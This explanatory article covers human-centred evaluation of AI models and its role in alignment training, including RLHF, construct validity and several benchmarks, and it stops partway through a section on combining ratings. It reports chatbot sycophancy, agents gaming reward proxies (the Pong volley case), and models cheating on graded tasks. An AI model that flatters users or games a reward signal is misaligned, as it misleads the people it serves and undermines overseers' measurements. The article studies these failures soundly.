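# Human-centred evaluation and its use in aligning AI models with human values

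## What human-centred evaluation is and how it reaches training

Human-centred evaluation means testing an AI model by people's judgements of its behaviour or by its effects on people. Examples include asking a paid worker to choose the better of two chatbot replies, and running a trial that follows users for weeks to find out whether the advice they got helped them. Developers use it to assess qualities that no program can check, such as tact or respect for people's right to make their own decisions. They also train their models on the results, so a mistake in the evaluation can cause a recurring fault in a model's behaviour.

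Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her boyfriend forgot her birthday, spends most evenings with his friends and calls her oversensitive when she complains. She asks whether she should leave him. The chatbot could reply that he is manipulating her, that her instincts are right and that she deserves better. Or it could point out that it has heard only her side, ask what happened when she last raised the matter with him, and go through the reasons for staying and for leaving. Such requests are fairly common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 639,000 conversations with the company's Claude models and found that roughly 6% were requests for personal guidance. Of those requests, 12%, or about 4,500 conversations, concerned relationships.

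The better reply could be the one the user likes, the one an informed judge (such as a couples counsellor) would approve, or the one that leaves the user better off six months later. These can differ. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Yet in a three-week trial by the same team, people with a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with a neutral one. Participants in the experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also rated a sycophantic model higher for quality, but were less willing to repair the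 conflict they had discussed with it.

Approval does not guarantee benefit either. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent 20 minutes talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. An automatic grader, trained on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and counsellors, screened the chatbot's messages, and on manual review only 0.09% of them looked potentially harmful. About 75% of the people who received advice later reported following it, but after two to three weeks their well-being was no higher than that of a control group who had chatted about hobbies. The trial shows that advice can pass a safety check built on professional opinion, and that people can act on it, without any measurable gain. It does not show that good advice is useless,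 because participants had only one short conversation and the grader checked for harm, not for how good the advice was.

OpenAI has already chosen between the two replies. According to its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), ChatGPT should help a user think through "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" rather than give an answer. This is a defensible decision about what to approve, but chat logs cannot show whether users end up better off for it. Anthropic acknowledges that the transcripts in its own analysis give little idea of how people acted afterwards.

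### Constructs, proxies and answer keys

A human judgement is a rating, choice or comment that a person gives about a model's output. The person who gives it is a rater, who may be a crowd worker, an expert or a user. A human-valued outcome is a result in someone's life that matters to them, such as health, learning or a repaired relationship. A construct is the quality that an evaluator wants to measure, such as helpfulness. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which anyone can measure directly. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for a construct or an outcome.

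In the break-up case, the construct might be respect for the woman's autonomy, and the proxy might be a counsellor's score from 1 to 7. Such constructs are often contested as well as abstract, as *Position* (2025) points out about generative AI in general. Two counsellors can agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about how far respect for autonomy allows a chatbot to voice an opinion. Outcomes need proxies too. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being with questionnaires, which only indirectly measure how well someone's life is going.

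A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as maths problems or multiple-choice questions, with an answer key, so a program can mark it in seconds and two laboratories will get the same mark for the same answers. Even so, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for language models, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading if the tasks are only weakly linked to what the benchmark is meant to measure. Human-centred evaluation has the same problem, and there is also no answer key for the woman's question. The evaluator has to decide whose opinion to use instead, or wait and see what happens to her.

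*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Stanford University, sorts evaluations into three levels. Model-level evaluation assesses what the system produces, and includes benchmarks and the counsellor's scoring of the text of two replies. Human-level evaluation assesses how people experience the system, for instance whether the woman found the reply caring or felt talked down to. Societal-level evaluation assesses real-world impact, such as whether people who take their relationship troubles to a chatbot resolve more of them, or stop confiding in friends.

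The level of a rating depends on both who gives it and what it is about. A hired rater's score describes a piece of text, while the same score from the woman herself describes her experience, and Ziems and colleagues warn that the two kinds of rater do not always agree. They also point out that people tend to overrate a new tool, which is a reason to run long studies. But studies of real-world impact are often complex and expensive, and a developer who needs thousands of judgements within a week will usually collect ratings of text.

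### How a language model is made

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base continues it with George W. Bush's name, then with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages, replies in two sentences with the name and the dates of Bush's two terms.

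In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good answers, often written by people, and train the model to reproduce them token by token. After this stage, the model reliably responds to a question with an answer.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own answers. Each answer receives a number for how good it is, called the reward signal, and the training procedure changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Lambert explains that fine-tuning on examples gives a model a specific response to imitate, whereas learning from human feedback also shows it which of two responses is better and which kinds to avoid. People only have to recognise the better reply to the woman, without being able to write the ideal one.

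The source of the number depends on the task. For some tasks, a program can check the answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2, a recent language model, was rewarded this way, with no human feedback at the reinforcement learning stage, because every prompt in its training set had an unambiguous check of correctness. Relationship advice has no such check, so developers collect human judgements, commonly as preference pairs (two responses to one prompt, with a record of which one the rater preferred). They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly raters would score a response. The reward model can mark far more answers than people could read. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective", and developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model being trained close to its starting point, to prevent it from being over-optimised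 for the proxy.

Alignment training is the training after pretraining that shapes how a model behaves towards people. It is seldom done in a single pass. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers in production repeatedly update the preference data, the reward models and the evaluation prompts, so evaluation and training continually influence each other.

### Four ways an evaluation can steer a model

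The least direct way an evaluation can affect training is by helping researchers choose what to work on. Anthropic used a language model to grade chats and found sycophancy in 9% of all guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The researchers chose to work on relationships because those conversations were more common and so contained more sycophantic replies in total. They then built training scenarios around the situations in which the evaluated model tended to give way. What that model learned depended on these scenarios and on how the researchers graded its answers.

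Developers also use evaluations to choose among candidate models. They may train a dozen versions with different data or settings and keep the one with the best score. Although the scores are not used to train any of the versions, choosing this way still favours whatever behaviour the evaluation rewards. If all twelve versions serve users equally well, the best score comes from luck or from some quirk that the raters like.

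An evaluation influences a model far more when it supplies the reward, because the score then shapes every update. Training can amplify a small bias among raters, such as a preference for long answers or for agreement, over many thousands of answers, rather than the bias affecting just one choice among twelve.

Finally, an evaluation can block a release. Ziems and colleagues describe evaluations as quality filters that determine whether and how companies deploy a model. Such a filter affects which model the public gets without changing the model itself. It can also fail, as it did in 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable and had to withdraw it. The company then changed how it used feedback and began work on measuring usefulness over the long term.

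The same set of ratings can serve all four purposes, but a good score is weaker evidence of quality once developers have selected or trained for it. Developers are often tempted to reuse ratings because collecting new ones costs money.

### From video clips to InstructGPT

The modern method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train software agents on tasks for which a person can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily demonstrate it or write a formula for it. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a reward predictor on the choices, trained the agent on the predicted reward, and then asked people to compare new clips of the agent. With 900 such comparisons, in less than an hour, a simulated robot learned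 to do backflips. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

The same paper reports an early case of a reward predictor capturing only part of the goal, which happened when the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training. An agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The researchers could recognise this as a failure because they could compare the predicted score with the game's true score.

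Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning and then ranked between four and nine model outputs per prompt. The team trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train GPT-3 further by reinforcement learning, which took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. For the main test, contractors again rated outputs, on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

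So the same kind of human rating served as both training data and test, which is the field's central difficulty. Once a model has been trained on raters' preferences, a high score from raters could mean that it now serves people better or that it has learned what raters reward. We can't tell which from the score alone, and a request for advice has no true score to check against, unlike a game of Pong.

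Ouyang and colleagues brought in a second group of raters who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. This result rules out the possibility that the model had merely learned the first group's personal tastes, but not errors that both groups share. Both came from the same vendors, and neither had written the prompts, so both had to guess from the text what a customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues also changed the instructions, asking raters to put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

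One of InstructGPT's faults shows how evaluation can miss an error that raters share. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. The team suspected that this hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told raters to reward humility about what one knows. A new rater with the same instructions would probably reward the hedging again.

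The reply that flatters the woman in the opening case could spread in the same way. If raters find it kinder, they choose it in the preference pairs, and training makes replies like it more common. Similar raters then report that the model has improved, regardless of what happens to her relationship. To find the error, the developer needs a held-out evaluation (a test kept out of training) that differs from the training data in more than who the raters are. For example, the developer could ask users some months later how things turned out.

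## Turning a value into something that can be scored

A developer who plans to ask users how things turned out still has to decide what to ask, just as a counsellor scoring the two replies to the woman with the inattentive boyfriend has to decide what to look for. Someone first has to define a good reply specifically enough that a stranger could check a transcript against the definition.

Construct validity, an idea in psychology that goes back to Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), is how well a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. No single number establishes it. A test of respect for autonomy should cover the main parts of that idea. Its scores should agree with other sensible measures of the same thing, and should not rise merely because replies get longer or more polite. Ideally, they would also predict something outside the test, such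 as whether users later feel that the decision was their own. Benchmark builders often skip this work. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* points out that only 16% of the 445 benchmarks in the review mentioned earlier included any statistical testing.

### From "respects autonomy" to a checklist

Evaluators usually start by naming the value and describing behaviour that would show its presence or absence. They then write observable criteria, choose realistic situations, and check that the criteria cover the value. They tend to repeat these steps, because writing the criteria exposes gaps in the definition.

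"Respects the user's autonomy" could mean leaving people alone or helping them reason about their own choices. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a user's boyfriend does well on the first reading and badly on the second. An evaluator might define the value as leaving decisions about the user's life to the user, and helping her make them for her own reasons and with accurate information. People can still dispute this definition, but it is specific enough for them to see what they disagree about.

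The evaluator then looks for behaviour that a reader could point to in a transcript. Each criterion gets a polarity, a label for whether the behaviour is beneficial or harmful.

| Criterion | Polarity | Example from the break-up conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the user's own goals when weighing the options | Beneficial | Asks what she wants from the relationship |
| Gives an opinion when asked for one, with reasons and limits | Beneficial | "I'd talk to him first, but I've only heard your side" |
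| Makes the decision for a user who wanted help thinking | Harmful | "You need to leave him" |
| Slants or omits information to push one option | Harmful | Calls him manipulative because he forgot a birthday |

The second criterion applies only if she asks for an opinion, so the scoring form needs a "not applicable" box.

The test situations matter as much as the wording. Some should make the behaviour difficult, for instance by having the user demand a verdict three times. Others should be cases where respecting autonomy means giving a short answer, such as when someone asks which of two trains is faster and doesn't want to discuss her goals. A model that counsels every user will get top marks if every test conversation is about a life decision.

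To check coverage, the evaluator goes back to the definition and looks for parts that no criterion covers. Here, nothing in the table covers what happens after the woman has decided. The evaluator therefore adds a fifth criterion, with harmful polarity: the model keeps arguing against her decision without offering new information.

### A criterion that measures something else

Another candidate criterion, "The reply says that the decision is the user's", looks just as reasonable but can be much worse at separating replies that respect autonomy from those that do not. Suppose a counsellor has sorted 40 replies into 20 of each kind. This criterion fits 18 of the respectful replies and 15 of the others, a difference of 3, because the chatbot often ends with "only you can decide", even after two paragraphs telling her to go. The criterion about making the decision for her fits 3 of the respectful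 replies and 16 of the others, a difference of 13.

The sentence accompanies respect for autonomy but is not part of it. MIT Media Lab draws a similar distinction between behaviours that are close in concept, such as compliments and excessive praise, and behaviours that only occur together, such as excessive praise and expressions of emotion towards the user. The difference causes problems once a developer trains on the score, because a model can learn to add one sentence to every reply while still giving orders.

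"The reply makes no recommendation" has a different flaw. It measures reticence, so it would reward an evasive answer to someone who had asked directly for an opinion. Evaluators can catch both mistakes with little effort by writing test replies that meet the criterion but lack the construct, or the reverse, such as a bossy reply with the disclaimer and a respectful one without it. If the bossy reply passes and the respectful one fails, the criterion needs rewriting.

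### ImpactBench

ImpactBench, released in October 2026 by the MIT Media Lab and partners including the University of Southern California and UC Berkeley, applies this kind of procedure to a very wide range of values. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, describes 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks. Each metric pairs an observable criterion with a polarity, either beneficial (460 metrics) or harmful (349). Language models drafted candidate metrics from experts' submissions and existing benchmarks, and researchers reviewed them all.

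The team tests every metric in three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version, which gives six conversations per metric. In each conversation, a language model plays a user with a hidden aim and raises certain points at set turns, so that every model under test meets the same critical moments. A model judge then reads the transcript and decides whether the behaviour occurred. Its verdict matched the majority of an outside expert panel in 83.3% of cases. With 809 metrics and ten models, there are 809 × 6 × 10 = 48,540 conversations.

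The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst models was also much larger for avoiding harm (38.6 percentage points) than for being helpful (15.9 points). In physical health, for example, models passed 72.9% of the beneficial metrics but only 34.9% of the harmful ones, largely because they offered diagnoses and recommended medication without a clinician's oversight. Models did worst in learning and skill development, where they passed 45.9% of the beneficial metrics and 16.3% of the harmful ones, followed by agency and purpose, at 56.0% and 43.9%.

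Some of the gap between models' scores on beneficial and harmful metrics may come from the scoring rule, so the gap alone does not show that models are better at doing good than at avoiding harm. A model passes a beneficial metric if the behaviour appears in the conversation, but passes a harmful one only if the behaviour never appears. If a model has a 15% chance of showing any given behaviour in each of eight replies, the chance that the behaviour appears at least once is 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73%. The model would then pass about 73% of beneficial metrics and 27% of harmful ones, even though it is equally likely to show either kind of behaviour. The simulated users' hidden aims also make the gap harder to interpret. Comparisons between models on the same metrics are safer because all ten models were scored by the same rule.

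Rankings are less safe because they shift with the weighting. In an invented example, model A passes 80% of beneficial metrics and 40% of harmful ones, while model B passes 66% and 56%. If the two groups of metrics count equally, B leads by 61 to 60. If every metric counts equally, A leads by 62.7 to 61.7, because there are 460 beneficial metrics and 349 harmful ones. The ImpactBench team therefore names no best model and leaves the weighting to readers. However, the sample "AI Nutrition Labels" on the home page of the project, MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, carry an overall grade, which requires a choice of weights.

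Whether a response passes can depend on how the value is defined. In one transcript, a model gave a user a balanced framework for a job decision, but when the user pressed for a definitive answer, it said to turn the offer down. MIT Media Lab presents this as a failure that emerged over the conversation. Under the definition in the table above, the model might have passed if it gave its answer as an opinion, with reasons. The two definitions differ on whether a model should respect a user's choice to press for an answer.

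The team's own checks leave similar questions open. Experts judged 75.9% of the scenarios they rated to be good or very good tests of their metrics, but the outside panel found the examples adequate in only 60.6% of assessments, and the team is still reviewing several definitions. Some results are also a reason to recheck the criteria behind them. Models avoided "soliciting continued engagement" in only 1.7% of the relevant evaluations. They may habitually manipulate users, or the judge may be counting ordinary closing offers such as "Shall I help you draft that message?"

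MIT Media Lab cautions that the scores describe behaviour under stress, not how often it occurs in ordinary use. It also cautions that passing a metric for supporting agency does not show that users become more autonomous.

### Tasks from everyday life

ImpactBench starts from values and uses invented situations to test them. OpenAI's *LifeVal*, announced in November 2026, is instead a benchmark of everyday tasks people need to get done, such as finding childcare, managing money and completing government paperwork.

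OpenAI began with two datasets on how people spend their days, the American Time Use Survey and the Multinational Time Use Study. It then asked a representative sample of people which tasks they most wanted a personal assistant to help with. A post on a Korean developers' forum, Park's *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), reports 3,995 respondents and 169 tasks. A Chinese account of OpenAI's accompanying paper, 凤凰网's *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026), reports more than 3,800 respondents and 148 tasks. It adds that the survey asked what people would pay, and that Americans would spend an estimated $1.7 trillion a year on a perfect assistant for these tasks.

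This is a sensible way to avoid testing only what researchers find interesting. But willingness to pay depends on having money. A poor family may value help with a food-assistance application more than a rich family values help with booking a flight, and still pay less for it. LifeVal does include a food-assistance application, for Texas. However, its published examples are mostly American, so the scores provide little evidence about paperwork elsewhere.

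The tasks require action as well as advice. A model may have to search a person's past chats for a relevant detail, use a browser and fill in a form. According to 凤凰网, one model grader checks whether the work was really done, and another gives a score of zero if it finds cheating. GPT-5.2 scored 49.3% and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 80.6%. Park warns that the second figure does not mean the model completed 80.6% of tasks, because it averages rewards over several attempts and may include partial credit. OpenAI has also used LifeVal for a year to decide what to improve, which makes the rise weaker evidence of progress. Outsiders cannot rerun the benchmark because they have neither the full task set nor the scoring code (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*).

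Scoring high on LifeVal can conflict with respecting autonomy. In one task, the model has to find the right kindergarten for a family that has moved. A model that compares the schools itself and presents a single choice has completed the task, but the parents may have wanted to weigh the schools themselves. The benchmark's designers would have to specify in the task which the parents wanted.

### Who writes the criteria

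Criteria can also come from behaviour specifications, in which developers describe how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. A specification is convenient because it is already written for the model being tested and often explains what to do when two values conflict. A test built from it can show whether a model departs from its developer's intentions, but not whether those intentions are good.

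Specifications and instructions also shape judgements that look independent. Ziems and colleagues observe that a project manager or client usually chooses which values to prioritise, and the people who label the data seldom do. If raters score autonomy with a guide the developer wrote, it is not surprising that they agree with the developer.

Domain experts know about harms that users and engineers may miss. ImpactBench grew out of an October 2025 workshop where, according to MIT Media Lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI*, 80 experts from over 40 institutions developed ways to evaluate AI's effects on people. OpenAI worked with more than 80 licensed mental health experts on MentalHealthBench, according to *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). A counsellor can say which replies tend to make a frightened person withdraw, but her training gives her no special authority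 to decide how much independence a person should want.

Developers have tried different ways of asking the public what values a model should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Participants voted on one another's statements on an online platform called Polis and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned statements with broad support across opinion groups into principles and trained a model on them. About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's existing one. The public version put more weight on impartiality and accessibility, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) found in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the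 resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, with similar ability in language and maths. The exercise led to one small lasting change in Anthropic's own constitution, a principle on disability rights added for its Claude 3 models.

People agree easily on general principles, but those principles are hard to score. Almost everyone will vote for an AI that respects people's choices, including people who would judge the two break-up replies differently. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI therefore asked more than 1,000 people living in 19 countries to rank specific answers to contested prompts and explain their rankings. The company also had a language model rank the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec (its behaviour specification), and studied where the two rankings differed. Participants mostly agreed with the Spec. OpenAI clarified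 some passages in response, but did not act on other requests, including ones to allow political content tailored to particular audiences and erotica for adults.

In both exercises the developer chose the questions and decided which answers to accept. The OpenAI design at least produces disagreements specific enough to become criteria, and a record of which ones the company rejected.

### Preferences or values

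Ranking replies rests on the assumption that a model should aim for what people prefer, which some researchers dispute. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach "preferentist" and traces it to economic theories of rational choice.

A common version treats people as noisily rational. Each option has a utility, a number for how much the person values it, and people choose better options more often but not always. For two replies A and B, with utilities U(A) and U(B), the simplest form is:

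P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

If raters choose the flattering reply 73% of the time, the formula puts its utility about 1 unit above that of the balanced reply. If they split evenly, the difference is 0. The calculation is the same whether raters chose the flattering reply because it was kind, because it was shorter, or because they misjudged the situation.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this discards too much information. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and a single number does not record which ones. An even split could mean that the raters thought the replies equally good, or that each rater was torn between kindness and candour and could not trade one against the other. People also make systematic errors, such as being swayed by how a choice is framed, which the random noise in the formula does not represent. Preferences change with time and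 context, but a model trained on them keeps optimising for a fixed snapshot, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out.

They propose aligning a system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and having everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. Human comparisons would still be useful, but as judgements about whether a reply meets a standard. Raters would be asked something like "Which reply would a good adviser give her?" instead of "Which reply do you prefer?"

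Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman propose a way to collect such standards in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). Each participant talks with a chatbot about how a model should respond in a difficult case, and the conversation produces a "values card", which describes what to pay attention to when choosing well in that situation. Participants then judge whether one card is wiser than another for a given context. These judgements form a moral graph, in which each link records the context and points from one card to the card judged wiser. If a woman is deciding whether to leave her partner, one card might be about making her feel supported and another about helping her notice what she wants. If participants judge the second wiser, an evaluator can use that judgement to justify the first criterion in the table above.

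A trial with 500 Americans used three divisive prompts, one of them about abortion. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. These results are encouraging evidence about the method's legitimacy, but they do not show that a model trained on the graph would give better advice. The method also still relies on people's comparisons. Comparing values instead of replies gives people more reason to reflect, but a majority can still be wrong about which value is wiser.

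Defenders of preferences can reply that standards written by others need checking, and that the people affected are well placed to check them. An expert panel might decide that a model should never say what it thinks about a relationship, and many adults might find this patronising. Stakeholders also cannot negotiate a standard, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want, unless someone finds out what they object to.

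Users' preferences are evidence about whether a criterion is right, but they are not enough to overrule it. Suppose an evaluator shows 200 users pairs of replies that differ mainly in whether they meet one criterion, and 140 prefer the reply that fails it. Those users may be enjoying flattery, as people did in the experiments with sycophantic chatbots, in which case the criterion should stay. Or the criterion may be penalising a frank opinion they asked for, in which case it should change. The count is the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to read the users' reasons and, where possible, find out how they fared afterwards.

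## Choosing whose judgements to collect and how to combine them

The evaluator in the earlier example chose to ask 200 users, 140 of whom preferred the reply that failed a criterion. If the evaluator had instead asked 200 counsellors, or 200 people whose partners had left them on a chatbot's advice, most might have preferred the other reply. Whoever they ask, evaluators usually combine the answers into a single score, and the common ways of doing so can give a higher score to a reply that does harm on average.

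### Whom to ask

The easiest people to hire are crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through online platforms. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Pay for the 1,500 participants came to about £16,000, or less than 60p for each of the 27,172 exchanges they rated. Zhang, Milli and colleagues paid more for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), between $28 and $90 an hour in five countries, depending on the rater's education and country.

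Crowd workers can judge qualities that any careful reader can, such as clarity, politeness and relevance, but they are less reliable on accuracy. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, checked the facts in 50 PRISM conversations. Twelve responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the participant picked the option with the most mistakes. One participant, an expert on Italian comics, pressed a model until it made something up, while another dismissed accurate replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda. The sample shows that people sometimes reward errors, but it is too small to show how often.

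Judging medical or legal advice requires domain experts, who are scarce and charge professional rates. One way to save money is to have the public rate all of the advice and experts check part of it. HUMAINE Health, a project listed on Prolific's *Leaderboards* page, compares how the public judges AI health advice with how practising clinicians judge it.

For questions of value, on which experts have no special authority, an evaluator can recruit a representative sample of the public, matched to the population on traits such as age, gender and ethnicity. This takes more people and planning. The platform that Kirk and colleagues used offered census-matched samples only for the UK and the US, and each needed at least 300 people. Such a sample will also include many people who would never ask a chatbot about a relationship and have to imagine wanting the answer.

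Actual users know what they meant by a question and whether the answer was useful. Their ratings cost almost nothing to collect, since a thumbs-up button is enough. But the people who press it are not a representative sample, and those who have given up on the product never press it. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) makes a similar criticism of Chatbot Arena, a public site where anonymous visitors compare two models and vote.

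Finally, some people are affected by a conversation without taking part in it, like the boyfriend in the break-up case. He could point out that the chatbot had misjudged him, which neither the woman nor a hired rater is in a position to know. People like him are the hardest to consult, because an evaluator usually can't identify them and couldn't show them a private conversation anyway. A practical alternative is to recruit people who have been in a similar position and have them read invented conversations. None of the large datasets described below set out to sample such people.

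### How much the answer depends on who is asked

PRISM was an early attempt to link ratings to detailed information about the people who gave them. Its participants were born in 75 countries, though all spoke English and many were white, Western and educated. They first answered a survey about themselves and about how an AI model should behave. Most then held six conversations with AI models: two on any topic they liked, two on something connected with their values, and two on something controversial. In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

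The ranking of the models varied by participants' region. Compared with its overall rank, PaLM 2 was four places lower in the US, Llama 2 7B was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is probably noise. The rankings came from 1,246 people, so several regional groups cannot have been much larger than 100, and Kirk and colleagues found that the top-ranked model varied a good deal between random samples of 100 people. Rankings also varied by topic. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects and worse on everyday ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

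Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group chooses one model for everybody. A group of 100 American men tended to choose a model that the US population rated lower than the one chosen by 100 representative Americans. When the group was 100 white Americans, the average rating across the population was if anything higher, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular model was the top choice in only 45% of the cases in which Americans saw it, compared with the 25% or so expected by chance with four replies on screen.

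HUMAINE, a leaderboard run by the company Prolific, gives a more precise picture for the UK and the US. Prolific sells access to research participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that careful sampling matters. The current leaderboard covers 27 models, more than 20,000 participants and 22 demographic groups. The paper by Petrova and colleagues at Prolific reports an earlier version with 28 models and 23,404 participants. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then said which was better overall and on four narrower qualities.

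Age affected the rankings most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British people under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. But Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall with a probability of 95.6%, and also led in the older groups. Many models in the lower half were too close to separate, so a shift of two or three places there may mean very little. Participants chose their own topics, so part of the age gap could reflect different questions rather than different tastes.

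Asking more people does not help if their conversations with a model don't show the quality they are asked to judge. HUMAINE participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when judging the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely reveal these qualities. A developer who wants the public's view of safety would have to put people in situations where safety is at stake.

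The replies shown to raters can also limit which preferences they reveal. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model only produces secular replies, the data won't capture religious raters' preference, however many of them take part.

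To find out how common this is, the Meta team had YouGov survey 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four replies each. Some replies were written to reflect traditional or secular values, or to put security or self-expression first. People in every country spread across the whole range, while the English replies of 21 leading models clustered at the secular, self-expressive end and matched only 41% of people's preferences. The spread among people is partly noise, because each person's position on a dimension is based on roughly seven choices. The models' clustering is harder to explain away, because in 60 to 80% of cases, four replies sampled from a model included no traditional or security-minded reply.

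To remedy this, the researchers asked one model to write four replies "that represent diverse values", and the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%. In a test where another language model did the rating, models fine-tuned on the more varied replies learned to favour a chosen set of values, whereas models trained on ordinary samples barely changed. The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, 66% of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt.

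Raters may also use the same word for different things. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the 1,500 PRISM participants' written instructions to an imaginary AI model, truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But some people took truthfulness to mean cited sources or expert consensus, some wanted all sides so that they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. A reply that satisfies the first group can therefore fail the last. Among people who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% did not. Of all participants, 18% objected to a model that pushes opinions or is biased, and many of these wanted it to leave decisions to the user.

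These percentages are rough. The answers averaged 40 words, so someone who left out honesty may have taken it for granted. Two people sorting the same answers also agreed only moderately (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

A developer needs more than the right mix of ages and nationalities among raters. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) cites earlier research in which differences between individual raters were often larger than differences between demographic groups. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) grouped raters by the values that seemed to lie behind their judgements, and these groups predicted people's ratings far better than the same number of demographic groups did. A balanced sample still protects against leaving out whole populations, but it gives little information about what any one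 member of a group wants.

### From many judgements to one score

Suppose reply A urges a user to confront her partner tonight, and reply B suggests first thinking about how he might react. Compared with B, reply A leaves 60% of people better off by 1 unit, because the talk eases the tension between them and their partners. It leaves the other 40% worse off by 10 units, because the talk seriously damages the relationship. Assume everyone can tell which reply is better for them and votes for it.

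By majority vote, A wins 60 to 40. Its mean effect is nevertheless negative:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = 0.6 − 4 = −3.4

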